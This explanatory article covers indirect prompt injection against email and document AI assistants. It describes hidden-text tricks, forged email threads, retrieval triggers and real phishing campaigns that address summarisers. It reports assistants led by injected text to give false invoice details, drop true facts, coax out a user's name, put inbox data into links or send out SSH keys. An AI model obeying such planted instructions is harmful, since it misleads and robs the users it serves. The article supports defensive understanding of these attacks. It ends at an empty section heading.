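# Data leaks through an AI assistant's text output when an attack contains no links or attachments

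## What counts as a link-free attack, and what counts as a leak

An AI assistant, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot or Gemini in Gmail and Google Docs, is a product that uses a language model to read a user's emails, documents or web pages and answer in text. Some assistants can also send messages or fetch pages. Because these products read incoming mail, anyone who can email the user can give the model text that can change its answer. Exfiltration is security researchers' term for the movement of confidential information to someone not entitled to it. In many published cases of exfiltration from assistants, a link or an image carried the data. Whether an email containing only words is harmless depends largely on what happens after the model writes its answer.

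### How an assistant assembles its context

A language model writes each answer from its context, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, any content the product has retrieved, and the earlier conversation. According to Microsoft's technical documentation, when a user types a prompt into Microsoft 365 Copilot, it searches the emails, chats and documents that the user has permission to open and adds relevant text to the prompt. Microsoft calls this step grounding. Copilot then sends the enlarged prompt to the model and returns the response to the app. It can also draw on meetings, the web and attached files. Microsoft turns on access to work data by default for users with a Copilot add-on licence.

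Most of a mailbox is outside the model's context at any one time. A typical retrieval system converts the user's query into a list of numbers, ranks stored documents by how closely their numbers match, and passes only the top few to the model. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted malicious text in 11 standard document collections and found that ordinary queries never retrieved it unless it was tuned for retrieval. The text needs no such tuning when the user opens the attacker's email and asks for a summary, because the request selects the text.

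For example, an employee in an accounts department might ask an assistant to summarise a new email from an unfamiliar sender. The mailbox also holds a six-digit login code that arrived a minute earlier and a message with a supplier's bank details. The new email will enter the context. The code and bank details may enter too, if the product searches the mailbox for related material or if the email's wording leads the model to look for them.

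### Why the model has no dependable marker

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A database engine that receives a customer's name through a properly built query will never execute that name as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, regardless of who wrote them. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares this to a flaw in the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as voice, so a caller could whistle commands into the handset. The flaw lasted until AT&T redesigned its switches and moved the commands to a separate channel.

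Developers try to supply the missing marker by wrapping outside content in delimiters, labelling it by role, or training the model to rank instructions by source. OpenAI, for example, gives each instruction an authority level that its models should respect. These measures help, but they work by shaping the model's behaviour, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters, role labels and warnings "do not create a hard security boundary".

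Models can lose track of who wrote what even in a short, friendly message, when nobody is attacking them. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which the user pastes a text and then types a stray remark on the next line. In one case, a model included the remark "I barely slept last night" in the edited technical question. Every model made this kind of mistake, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 made it in 19.0% of cases and GPT-5.6-sol in 32.0%. Putting markers around the pasted text cut those two rates to 2.0% and 11.7%, and also telling the models to leave out everything outside the markers cut both to zero. These figures are not attack success rates, because the remarks contained no requests and nobody was trying to forge a marker.

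A formal argument explains why better training may never remove the problem completely. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model converts every token into a vector by the same rule, whatever its origin. The word "send" produces the same vector in the developer's instructions and in a stranger's email. Suppose a classifier has to judge from such internal representations whether a piece of text is trusted, and that trusted and untrusted text are equally common. The lowest error rate it can reach is

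P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). At a TV of 0.98 the best possible classifier still errs 1% of the time, and only a complete absence of overlap brings the error to zero.

The overlap is clear for the initial word vectors. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that it persists in later layers, where the model has already mixed in position and surrounding text. Their result rules out only a perfect guarantee, so failure rates could still be very low in practice. It also does not cover designs that enforce the separation outside the shared machinery, such as an external program that decides which actions the assistant may take.

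### Indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is text that an outsider places in content the assistant reads and that changes what the assistant does or says. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) credits the security firm Preamble with discovering prompt injection in May 2022 and the developer Simon Willison with naming it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker never interacts with the assistant directly.

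David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in their CV to approve them for interview. When the recruiter's software passes the CV to a model for scoring, the model may obey. The instruction doesn't have to be hidden. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. One attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI was written as a polite follow-up about restructuring materials.

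### Two meanings of "no links or attachments"

The phrase "no links or attachments" can describe the incoming message or the answer the assistant displays. A mail filter can inspect the message, but the answer does not exist until the model writes it. The answer's final form also depends on rendering, the step in which the app turns the model's raw text into what the user sees, including clickable links and loaded images. The accounts department example gives four combinations of message and answer.

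| Incoming email | Assistant's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Link | The email links to a fake login page, and the summary repeats the link. |
| Link | No link | The same email arrives, but the summary leaves the link out and the employee sees only words. |
| No link | No link | The email causes the summary to include a false security warning with a phone number to call. |
| No link | Link | The email causes the assistant to write a new link with the login code inside its address. |

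Rehberger demonstrated the phone-number variant in Google Docs. He placed text in a document that made the built-in AI features produce a scam message urging the user to call a number. He reported it to Google in June 2023 and described it as still unresolved at the end of 2024. A later demonstration against Gemini's email summaries took much the same form.

Assistants have also created new links in practice. In February 2024 Rehberger found that a phishing email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's inbox and place what it found, in invisible characters, inside a clickable link. Microsoft fixed the flaw by July. The email could not have contained the finished link, because the attacker did not yet know the data that went into it. An assistant still has to get the attacker's address from somewhere, though, and an email without a clickable link may spell it out as ordinary text.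 EchoLeak, a later Copilot vulnerability, needed no direct interaction with the user, according to Chang and colleagues.

Whether an application renders links can change which row a case belongs in. Amazon fixed a similar vulnerability in its Q for Business assistant by no longer rendering links, so the model could still write any text but the user had nothing to click. A defender can therefore infer very little about the answer from a clean incoming email.

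### The three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The accounts employee's assistant has the first two, because it reads the mailbox and a stranger's email. It is less clear whether it has the third. Willison interprets this condition broadly, to include tools that make a web request, load an image, or even just offer a link for the user to click.

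A clickable link leaks data only if the user clicks it. A phone number also relies on the user to act, and it needs even less software. The employee reads a warning in the summary, calls the number and reads the six-digit code to whoever answers. The attacker now has the code, although the assistant sent nothing. An outbound channel is therefore best defined as any route by which information gets from the assistant or its user to the attacker, including phone calls.

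Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an assistant following injected instructions could start such a disclosure by itself. Their injected text told Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. After a question about the weather, the chatbot asked about the user's plans and then about their work. When it learned that the user was a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it urged the user to follow a link that could carry the name to the attacker. The researchers played the user themselves, so the test is evidence about the model's ability to steer a conversation but not about how many people would go along with it.

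Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 502 participants, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. More than 90% of those who talked to a chatbot set up to request personal data disclosed some, compared with 24% of those given a form asking for similar information. These results may not apply to an email assistant, for two reasons. Participants most often gave their age, hobbies and country, which people guard less closely than a login code. The chatbot in the trial also belonged to the attacker, so typing an answer was already a disclosure, whereas a secret that an employee types into a company assistant reaches the attacker only if some further step sends it out.

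Some published design rules apply the third condition mainly to the software. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's list, advises that an assistant working without supervision should do at most two of three things: process untrustworthy input, have access to private data, and change things or communicate externally. A summariser that reads the whole mailbox but cannot send anything satisfies this rule, but its user can still make the phone call. Meta does warn that the rule is not sufficient on its own and does not cover lesser outcomes such as misinformation in the answer. A defender therefore needs to check the third condition for both the assistant and the person reading its output.

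### A leak and a false answer

Misinformation of this kind is a separate harm. Security practitioners distinguish a loss of confidentiality, where private information reaches someone it should not, from a loss of integrity, where information is wrong or altered. In a laboratory test, the security company Forcepoint hid injected text in an email and ran the email through an unprotected summariser. The summary gave the wrong dates and an invoice amount more than five times the real one. This misled the reader but did not expose any confidential data.

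A false answer can still cost more than a leak. If injected text replaces the supplier's bank details in the summary with the attacker's, the employee may pay a real invoice into the wrong account, and the company loses money even though no secret leaks. An accounts department would find it hard to accept Meta's description of misinformation as a lower-consequence outcome. A false answer can also turn into a leak, as the false security warning does when the employee reads out the code.

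Suppose instead that the injected text makes the assistant print the login code in the summary, and the employee closes the window. Nothing has leaked yet, because the employee could already open the email with the code, and Copilot, as Microsoft describes it, retrieves only what the signed-in user may already see. The code leaks only if it leaves through an outbound channel: the employee reads it out over the phone or forwards the summary to the sender, the app loads an image whose address contains the code, or the assistant posts its answer where the attacker can read it. A screenshot of a secret in a chat window may be good evidence that an outsider's words controlled the answer, but to establish exfiltration, an investigator also has to identify how the secret reached the outsider.

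## How text in an email or document takes control of the answer

To leak a secret through an assistant's answer, an attacker first has to influence that answer. Email makes this easier because the assistant and its user often receive different versions of the same message. An accounts employee may see a short note about an invoice while the model receives the note plus several sentences that never appear on the employee's screen. In September 2026, researchers also altered summaries using visible text, which is harder to defend against.

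### From delivery to the displayed summary

Most business emails arrive as HTML, the markup language of web pages. The source contains the message's words and tags that set fonts, colours and layout. The employee's mail app uses those tags to display the message. If a tag makes a sentence white on a white background, the employee cannot see it, but it is still in the source.

An assistant's software usually takes text from the email or document and puts it into a prompt, rather than looking at the screen. Forcepoint used a simple system of this kind in a laboratory test in August 2026, as Gibney reported in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. An Outlook add-in read the message. A script then joined the body and headers (the sender, recipient, date and subject lines) into one block of text and sent it to a language model. The add-in displayed the model's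 summary in Outlook.

The table follows a sentence in white text through such a system.

| Step | What the software does | Effect on the white sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The mail server stores the message with its HTML source. | It stays in the source. |
| Display of the email | The mail app applies the styling and draws the message. | The employee cannot see it. |
| Text extraction | The assistant's software takes the words from the source. | It comes out with the visible words. |
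| Prompt assembly | The software adds the words to the developer's instructions and the user's request. | It becomes part of the model's context. |
| Generation | The model writes a summary from the whole context. | It can change the summary. |
| Display of the summary | The app shows the summary to the employee. | The employee sees its effect but not its words. |

Many text extraction tools drop an email's styling and keep its words. The white sentence hidden from the reader therefore reaches the model in the same form as the visible ones, with no sign that the sender concealed it. Word-processor files and PDFs carry the same risk because colour and size are formatting there too.

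In *PromptSpy*, a Forcepoint simulation of an office where several AI agents write and process mail, Kumar describes an email with hidden text as having two readers. In the demonstration, the person sees only the visible message, while the assistant also receives hidden HTML, metadata and fake system markers, which imitate the labels developers use to set off their own instructions. The simulator does not execute injected instructions, so it shows how the two readers receive different content but does not measure how often an attack works. Kumar also lists other tasks assistants perform on incoming mail, such as ranking it by priority, drafting replies and extracting tasks. Hidden text that can change a summary could plausibly change those outputs too.

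The employee may not have to ask for a summary. By July 2025, Gmail's mobile app was producing summaries automatically, according to TechSpot's *Google Gemini vulnerable to a stupidly easy prompt injection attack in Gmail*. The model in such an app can process a stranger's message before the user has decided whether to trust it.

### How senders hide text

Attackers most often hide the text with styling. They can set the font size to zero or one pixel, match the text colour to the background, make the text almost transparent, or put it in a box with no height or width. The words still reach the model because they are between tags like any other text. To recognise them as invisible, the extraction software would have to work out how the message looks when displayed, as a mail app does. Checking the text colour alone is not enough, because white text is readable on a dark background.

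Mail programs remove some of this styling, but not reliably. Gibney found that Outlook's normal editor strips hiding styles from pasted text, so a sender can hide text there with little more than white letters on a white background. When Forcepoint sent the message from a program instead, as an attacker could, the hidden styling survived delivery and display.

Attackers can also hide instructions in HTML comments, which are notes that developers leave in a page's source and that browsers and mail apps never display. Particle.news' *Researchers Confirm 10 Live Indirect Prompt Injections Targeting AI Agents*, which covers injections that Forcepoint found on live websites in April 2026, mentions comments alongside one-pixel and near-transparent text. A comment reaches the model if the software passes on the raw source. Comments are easier to remove than white text because the markup labels them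 as comments, and many extraction tools discard them by default.

Some hidden text needs no HTML. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no visible shape. A zero-width space, for example, marks a place where a line may break. In November 2025, Forcepoint's *Invisible Prompts Turn AI Summaries into Attack Vectors* reported web pages that combined zero-width spaces with white-on-white text. Unicode also has a block of Tag characters, with an invisible counterpart for each basic Latin letter, digit and punctuation mark, so a sender can write a whole sentence in them. Because they are characters and not formatting, they survive conversion to plain text, and the model receives them as tokens like any others. Many models can work out which letters they stand for, though this ability varies by model.

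Attackers can combine these methods. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoice-fraud emails that Sublime Security observed in October 2026. The senders wrote their instruction in Tag characters and put it inside an element with a one-pixel white font and no height or width. They also marked the element so that screen readers, which read text aloud to blind users, would skip it. Removing the styling would still not have made the instruction readable to a human analyst. The visible text also contained fabricated reply chains.

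### Why claims of authority can work

Training partly explains why a model would act on a sentence hidden from the employee. Developers train assistants to follow instructions, and an instruction in an email looks much like one from the user. Chang and colleagues tested this with 11 language models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna, that answered questions using retrieved documents. In one of the documents, the researchers claimed that only their text came from a trusted source and that everything else was misinformation, and they demanded the answer "Yes".

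Once the system retrieved that document, most models answered "Yes" to almost any question. The researchers excluded questions that the models answered "Yes" without the attack. Instruction-trained models were generally more vulnerable than versions without that training, and larger models were no safer. All of these models are smaller and older than those in today's leading assistants, so the success rates may not apply to those assistants.

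Claims of authority in an email or document are often true. People write that a new schedule replaces the old one, or that the recipient should ignore an earlier draft. A summariser has to take such statements into account, because a summary that gave a date from the old schedule would be wrong. The model can judge these statements only by their wording and position in the context, and it cannot confirm them with anyone. An outsider can therefore disguise an instruction as an ordinary correction, and the better a model is at handling real corrections, the more readily it may accept a false one.

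### Forcepoint's test with hidden text

Gibney used this kind of false correction in the August 2026 test. The summariser ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with a two-sentence instruction to act as an email summariser and summarise the email provided. The summariser had none of the usual protections. The instruction did not warn the model about outside content, and the script did not mark where the headers ended and the body began. Forcepoint used invented data and a temporary Microsoft account created for the test.

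The team prepared two emails that looked almost the same in Outlook. One was clean, and the other contained a passage in white text of zero size. The passage described the visible message as a superseded draft, supplied different details as the authoritative record, and asked the model not to mention the notice. In that email, the employee saw 537 characters and the model received 1,009, nearly half of them injected. The only visible trace was some extra white space above the sign-off, which Gibney says a sender could easily avoid.

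Forcepoint ran each email through the summariser ten times and fixed the criteria for success before the runs.

| Outcome | Clean email | Injected email |
|---|---|---|
| Summary gives the false amount of €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Summary gives the false date and time, 3 September 2026 at 14:00 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Summary names Diego Siciliani | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Summary gives the deadline of 21 August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

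The lower two rows matter as much as the false amount. If a summary had included both sets of details, the employee might have noticed the contradiction and opened the original. None of the injected summaries included both, and none mentioned the notice, the draft or the authoritative record. The timing would not have made anyone suspicious either. The injected runs differed by only about half a second to a second and were mostly faster, probably because the model wrote less.

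Gibney acknowledges that the test used only one message, one model and one set of ten runs for each email, on a system built in the most vulnerable way possible. The test also combined hidden text with a command, so it could not separate their effects. Gibney expects other models to behave similarly in an unguarded system, but did not test any.

The temperature setting also limits what the test can show. Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses each token, and Forcepoint set it to 0 to make the test as reproducible as possible. At that setting, running the same email ten times is close to repeating a single observation. The runs show that a complete and silent takeover of a summary is possible, and that the effect was stable for this email. They cannot establish how often a different email would succeed, or whether the same one would work at a higher temperature.

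### A forged thread with no hidden text

On 28 September 2026, Forcepoint published a follow-up that separated the two factors. Gibney also led this study, according to Ahmed's *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (2026). This time the attack used a forged email thread. The real message concerned a supplier review on 24 August and an unpaid invoice for €8,650. In its body, the researchers added text that looked like a second email, with its own sender, recipient, date and subject lines. The fake email changed the date to 3 September and the invoice amount to €46,200.

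The researchers presented the forged email in three ways: in plain view, below 30 blank lines, and hidden from the reader. They made two versions of each, one with an explicit command to the AI and one without. This produced six test emails, and they ran each one ten times, for a total of 60 runs. 三村 (2026), in *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能*, a report for a Japanese security news site, gives these results:

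- **False details.** The false amount and date appeared in all ten summaries of each of the six emails. This includes the email that had the forged message in plain view and no command.
- **True details with a command.** Forcepoint had chosen four true facts in advance. All four disappeared from the summaries of the three emails that contained a command, whether the forged message was in plain view, below the blank lines or hidden.
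- **True details without a command.** Thirty blank lines were enough by themselves to remove half of the true information.

These results help explain the August test. Neither the hidden styling nor the command was necessary to get a false amount into the summary. The command seems to have kept the true details out. That still helps an attacker, because a summary with two different amounts might prompt the employee to check.

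An employee who reads the whole email can see a forged message left in plain view and may recognise it as false. Blank lines reduce this risk to the attacker, since the employee has to scroll down to find the message. But many people ask for a summary so that they don't have to read the email, and for them the position of the forged text makes little difference.

The follow-up shares most of the August test's limits. According to 三村, Forcepoint again used invented data, a temperature of 0 and a summariser with no protections, and tested only one mail client and screen layout. The study does not show that any commercial product behaves this way, and Forcepoint did not observe a real campaign. 三村 also cautions against calling the result a vulnerability in Claude or Outlook.

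The forged thread is harder to fix than the attack in the August test. That attack used white text of zero size and a request to keep quiet about it, both of which a defender could identify as abnormal. Software that removed hidden text before the model received it would have stopped the attack. The forged thread is in plain view, so it has no hidden text to remove. It also contains no command, so a detector that searches for phrases about ignoring instructions will not find one. The model received a thread in which a later message gave a new date and a higher amount, and it summarised that thread faithfully.

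The weakness is partly that email programs usually copy earlier messages into the body of a reply, along with lines showing who sent them and when. Those lines are ordinary text that any sender can type or change. 三村 reports Forcepoint's explanation that the false header lines led the model to treat the second message as the newer one. This mistake is more likely when a summariser joins the real headers and the body into one text, as Forcepoint's did in August, because genuine and forged header lines then look alike.

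Reading the text more carefully would not fully solve this problem, because a careful human who saw only the same text could make the same mistake. The software would have to check the mailbox to find out whether the supplier really sent a second message. Even that check has limits, because a genuine thread can include messages between other people that the employee never received.

### Messages the user never opens

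In both Forcepoint tests, the summariser received the attacker's email directly. An assistant that searches a whole mailbox can also retrieve a message the employee has never opened, if the search ranks it highly enough. Chang and colleagues regard this retrieval as the main obstacle for attackers and studied how an attacker could get past it.

The lists of numbers, or vectors, that such a search compares come from an embedding model, which gives texts on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of how closely a question matches a document is cosine similarity:

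sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the two vectors, u · v is their dot product, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. The result runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean a closer match. If the system retrieves the top five documents, it will include an injected text that matches the question more closely than the fifth-best genuine document does.

A bare command gets a low similarity score because it is unrelated to the user's question. Chang and colleagues therefore split the malicious text into an attack fragment, which contains the instructions for the model, and a trigger fragment, a short run of tokens that serves only to raise the score. They found good triggers by repeatedly submitting candidates to the embedding model and keeping the ones that scored best. They did not need to know how the embedding model worked internally or what else was in the collection.

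In one comparison, a trigger raised the similarity of unrelated attack fragments from about −0.1 to as much as 0.76, while the fifth-best genuine document in a medical collection averaged about 0.64. Triggers of five to ten tokens achieved nearly perfect retrieval in seven of the 11 collections. Finding a trigger cost as little as $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embedding model. Copying the expected question into the malicious text worked much less well, with a retrieval rate of about 20% in one of the harder collections.

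Competition from relevant documents mattered more than the size of the collection, which made no clear difference. In a collection of 8.8 million documents, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. This suggests that a planted email has a better chance when the employee asks about something the mailbox barely covers than when they ask about a supplier with hundreds of genuine messages. However, longer triggers often succeeded even against strong competition.

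An attacker also has to guess the user's question and the target system's embedding model. The question matters because the researchers built each trigger for a particular query. In an accounts department, guessing it may not be difficult, since someone will probably ask about payment terms or overdue invoices. Triggers built with a small Qwen embedding model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the target system used OpenAI's. Triggers built with OpenAI's model transferred better, with an average retrieval rate of 74% across the models tested. Chang and colleagues conclude that a successful attacker probably needs some knowledge of the target system, or a good guess.

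They then tested the whole chain. A user asked a team of AI agents to summarise the workflow for deal checkout and broker confirmation, which many genuine emails in the mailbox already covered. In over 80% of trials, a single planted email led GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to run a program that sent out the user's SSH keys, files that let their holder log in to other computers. The agents could run programs, so the keys left through the program and not through the text of an answer. With an assistant that can only write text, the same retrieval method would let the attacker influence the answer but would not by itself deliver the keys.

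Chang and colleagues criticise earlier studies for assuming that the malicious text was already in the assistant's context, for example by placing it in the latest email and having the user ask about that email. This objection is fair for a large document library but weaker for an inbox, where people often ask about new messages and some apps summarise them automatically.

Their finding that plain injected text was never retrieved is also limited, because the text they planted was a general demand to answer "Yes" and had no subject in common with the users' questions. If an accounts employee asks how much the company owes a supplier, a forged thread about that supplier's invoice may rank near the top because it is relevant. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Forcepoint tested that combination.

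## What email filters inspect, and which campaigns have been found

An injected email has to reach the mailbox before an assistant can summarise or retrieve it, and most companies filter incoming email. Much of that filtering consists of checking links and attachments. An email that contains only text has neither, but the filter's other checks still apply. Security companies have recently found real emails in which criminals address AI assistants, although they have found far more hidden text that criminals wrote to mislead the filters.

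### What a mail filter checks

Filters usually check the sender first. The owner of a domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, using the SPF standard, and can sign each message cryptographically, using DKIM. A third standard, DMARC, checks whether the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the visible From line. These standards help establish where a message came from, but a criminal can register a new domain and pass all three. Filters therefore also consider reputation, such as how long a domain has been sending mail and whether the sender has written to the company before.

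The filter then compares each link in the message with records of malicious sites and may visit the link from an isolated machine to see where it leads. It may open attachments in a sandbox, a sealed virtual computer where malware can run without doing damage. Classifiers trained on earlier spam and phishing score the wording, and other software looks for signs that the sender is impersonating a brand or an executive.

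| Check | What it examines | Use against an email with only words |
|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | Sending server, signature and domain | Still works, but a hijacked genuine account passes |
| Sender reputation | History of the domain, server and sender | Still works, but is weaker if the sender uses a trusted service |
| Link checks | Web addresses in the message | Nothing to examine |
| Attachment sandbox | Files | Nothing to examine |
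| Wording classifier | Subject and body | Still works, if the text resembles known fraud |
| Impersonation checks | Names, branding and signatures | Still work, if the sender poses as someone else |
| Hidden-text checks | Styling and invisible characters | Still work, unless the injected text is in plain view |

In July 2025, Marco Figueroa of 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme, described an email that carried a hidden instruction for Gemini. "Spam filters see only harmless prose," he wrote, as quoted in Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*. This is a fair description of link and attachment checks, but a filter that reads the HTML source can easily find white text of zero size. It would still need to distinguish malicious hidden text from legitimate uses. Marketers routinely hide a line at the top of a newsletter so that it appears as the inbox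 preview, so blocking every hidden sentence would also block a lot of wanted mail.

An email can also contain both HTML and plain-text versions of its body, and a mail app normally displays only one. Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint says in TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents* that the two versions were completely different in some recent attacks. A filter that checked only the displayed version would miss an instruction that an assistant might read in the other.

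### Fraud without a malicious link or file

Invoice fraud has always depended heavily on wording, so it gives some idea of how the remaining checks perform. IRONSCALES, an email security company, describes a demand for $74,250 sent to the accounts-payable address of a healthcare organisation. The outer message had no links, and its two attachments, an invoice and a US tax form, scanned clean. The email passed SPF because the attacker had taken over the mailbox of a real small business. Below the demand were three invented earlier replies, including one in which an internal finance approver appeared to authorise the payment. Automated triage classed the email as promotional bulk mail with high confidence, and a human analyst had to correct it.

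IRONSCALES sells email protection and chose this example, so it shows how several checks can fail on the same message but not how often they do. The most interesting failure is that the wording classifier labeled the message as advertising, even though the text contained the whole fraud, including the forged approval.

Criminals also run this kind of fraud on a large scale. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers found a campaign of more than a million emails in early August 2026. The senders posed as top executives and told accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. The emails included a forged thread about invoices from the software company ServiceNow. According to Microsoft (2026), the body approved the "invoice below" and invited the reader to ask for a PDF if they needed one. The chief executive's name appeared in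 the sender's display name, the reply-to name and the signature. A filter can use such details even when an email has no link, for example by comparing the name with the accompanying email address.

The thread in these emails resembles the one that Forcepoint forged to change a summary. The criminals appear to have written theirs for human readers, but an assistant that summarised the email could have repeated the invented history as fact. Such cases would be hard to count because the email contains no instruction to a model, so a security team would record it as ordinary invoice fraud even if an assistant's summary had made it more convincing.

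### The invisible characters of February 2026

The largest published count of hidden characters in email had little to do with AI assistants. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes Microsoft's search for hidden instructions in its customers' email. The researchers wrote a detection rule for Unicode Tag characters, which are invisible counterparts of ordinary letters. The first version also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After the researchers excluded these emojis, most of the remaining matches were harmless and came from email security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers who were forwarding or testing messages.

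The signature matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and over 1.3 million on 9 February. The campaign behind the increase almost stopped at weekends and peaked at 2.37 million messages in a day. Weekday volume had fallen by about 80% by late March, and the high-volume phase ended after 15 May.

The researchers examined a sample of the messages behind those counts and found no instructions to an AI assistant, although the counts alone could have suggested a huge wave of prompt injection. The emails advertised business loans and credit, and the sender had inserted an invisible character into words such as "funding". The recipient still sees the whole word, but a filter that searches for it finds two fragments. The extra character can also disrupt a classifier by changing how the software splits the text into tokens.

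Most of the flagged messages also contained links. The attackers sent the emails through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing service that routes every link through its own tracking addresses. As a result, the emails came from servers with a good reputation, and their links led first to a reputable company. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that invisible characters don't change how its moderation system classifies such messages. However, the campaign had used its service for about three months, which makes that assurance less comforting.

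Microsoft says its own filter flagged over 99% of the messages using layers that did not depend on the characters. These layers included authentication, classifiers, brand-impersonation checks, and reputation checks on senders, servers and links. The filter can also take a picture of an email and extract the visible words, which recovers "funding" as a whole word.

This is good evidence that layered filtering works against bulk phishing, but weaker evidence that it would stop a text-only email to one accounts employee. Microsoft, which sells the filter, did not publish how many messages each layer caught, and some of the layers examine links. The attackers also sent from about 150 finance-themed domains with very similar names, which gave the reputation checks a lot of evidence. Reading the picture alone would not expose a hidden instruction, because the hidden words do not appear in it.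 The filter would have to compare the picture with the source and determine why the source contains more text.

### Hidden text that targets filters

Other companies have also found ordinary phishing emails that contain hidden text meant for the filter. By July 2026, the security company Barracuda had identified more than a million phishing attacks that used "text salting", which means hiding a large amount of harmless text in the message (Cyber Daily, *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks*, 2026). Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, give two examples from their own detections. One scam email contained the text of a genuine Adidas newsletter at zero size, and another contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. Neither passage gives instructions to a model. The attacker hopes that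 enough innocent words will make a classifier label the email benign instead of suspicious.

A few senders do include instructions for the filter. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports that a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 contained hidden text telling any language model to classify the email as benign. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, describe a phishing email with a malicious link, a long blank space, and a passage that imitates a browser's record of its open tabs and an AI's notes to itself. Sublime infers that the passage was meant for a security scanner, but the passage looks at least as much like the information that an assistant built into a browser would receive.

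Sublime uses "indirect prompt injection" for text that misleads a security system and "direct" for text that instructs an email assistant. Most researchers call the second kind indirect, so outsiders can misread Sublime's figures. Bertiger and Wescott say that the indirect kind, in Sublime's sense, is the most frequent form they see. They say the type of injection familiar from headlines is rare, at less than 1%, but do not give the counts behind that figure. In May 2026 they considered attacks on assistants that manage a mailbox to be mostly proof of concept, and expected few real ones until such assistants became common.

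### Emails that address an assistant

In July 2025, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts inside benign-looking emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises a more detailed example that the company published on 7 October 2026. The email looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox in the From and To lines. It came from a public-sector domain and carried a spam score that marked it as trusted, so reputation checks were little help.

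The message targeted both the employee and the assistant. The employee received a password-protected attachment, with the password in the body of the email. This encryption can keep a filter from inspecting a file, and Barracuda says that opening this one would lead to stolen credentials or malware. The email also contained a hidden instruction for the assistant. If the employee overlooked the email, the instruction could make an assistant's summary present it as legitimate or urgent and so bring the employee back to the attachment, through which the theft would occur.

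Barracuda also described an invoice email in which a hidden block told the AI summarising it to add a false priority action about changing a supplier's payment details. This is closer to an attack by words alone, because the false instruction in the summary is enough to misdirect a payment, even if the assistant can't send anything and the employee opens no file. The victim would lose money rather than confidential information.

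Sublime observed its own case on 22 October 2026, which Trent describes in detail. The senders hid the emails' instruction twice, by writing it in Tag characters and by styling it. The visible message demanded about $88,000 on behalf of a cybersecurity company and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. It appeared to come from a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's organisation. Most recipients were financial controllers, who can often approve payments.

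The hidden instruction was for an AI agent to forward the email and its PDF attachment to an address at the recipient's own company that looked like one for accounts payable. An invoice that arrives from the financial controller's mailbox might seem to have the controller's approval. The attacker did not ask for a password, a code or any other data, and the forwarded message would have stayed inside the company. The attack required an assistant with permission to forward mail. An assistant that can only write text could have mentioned the instruction in a summary but not carried it out.

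Sublime tried the message on several models. Some left out the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some flagged the injection and recommended reporting the email. Sublime's detection signals also included a first-time sender, a suspicious financial request and a fabricated thread. These would remain if the attacker removed the hidden instruction.

Both companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. Sublime Security's product page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the invoice case beside a 21 October company announcement about stopping email prompt injection. Sublime observed the campaign the next day. The companies' commercial interest is a reason for caution about how common or dangerous the attacks are, but a weaker reason to doubt that the emails exist. Sublime's researchers had also played down the threat five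 months earlier. Barracuda did not say how widespread its campaign was.

### Injected text on the public web

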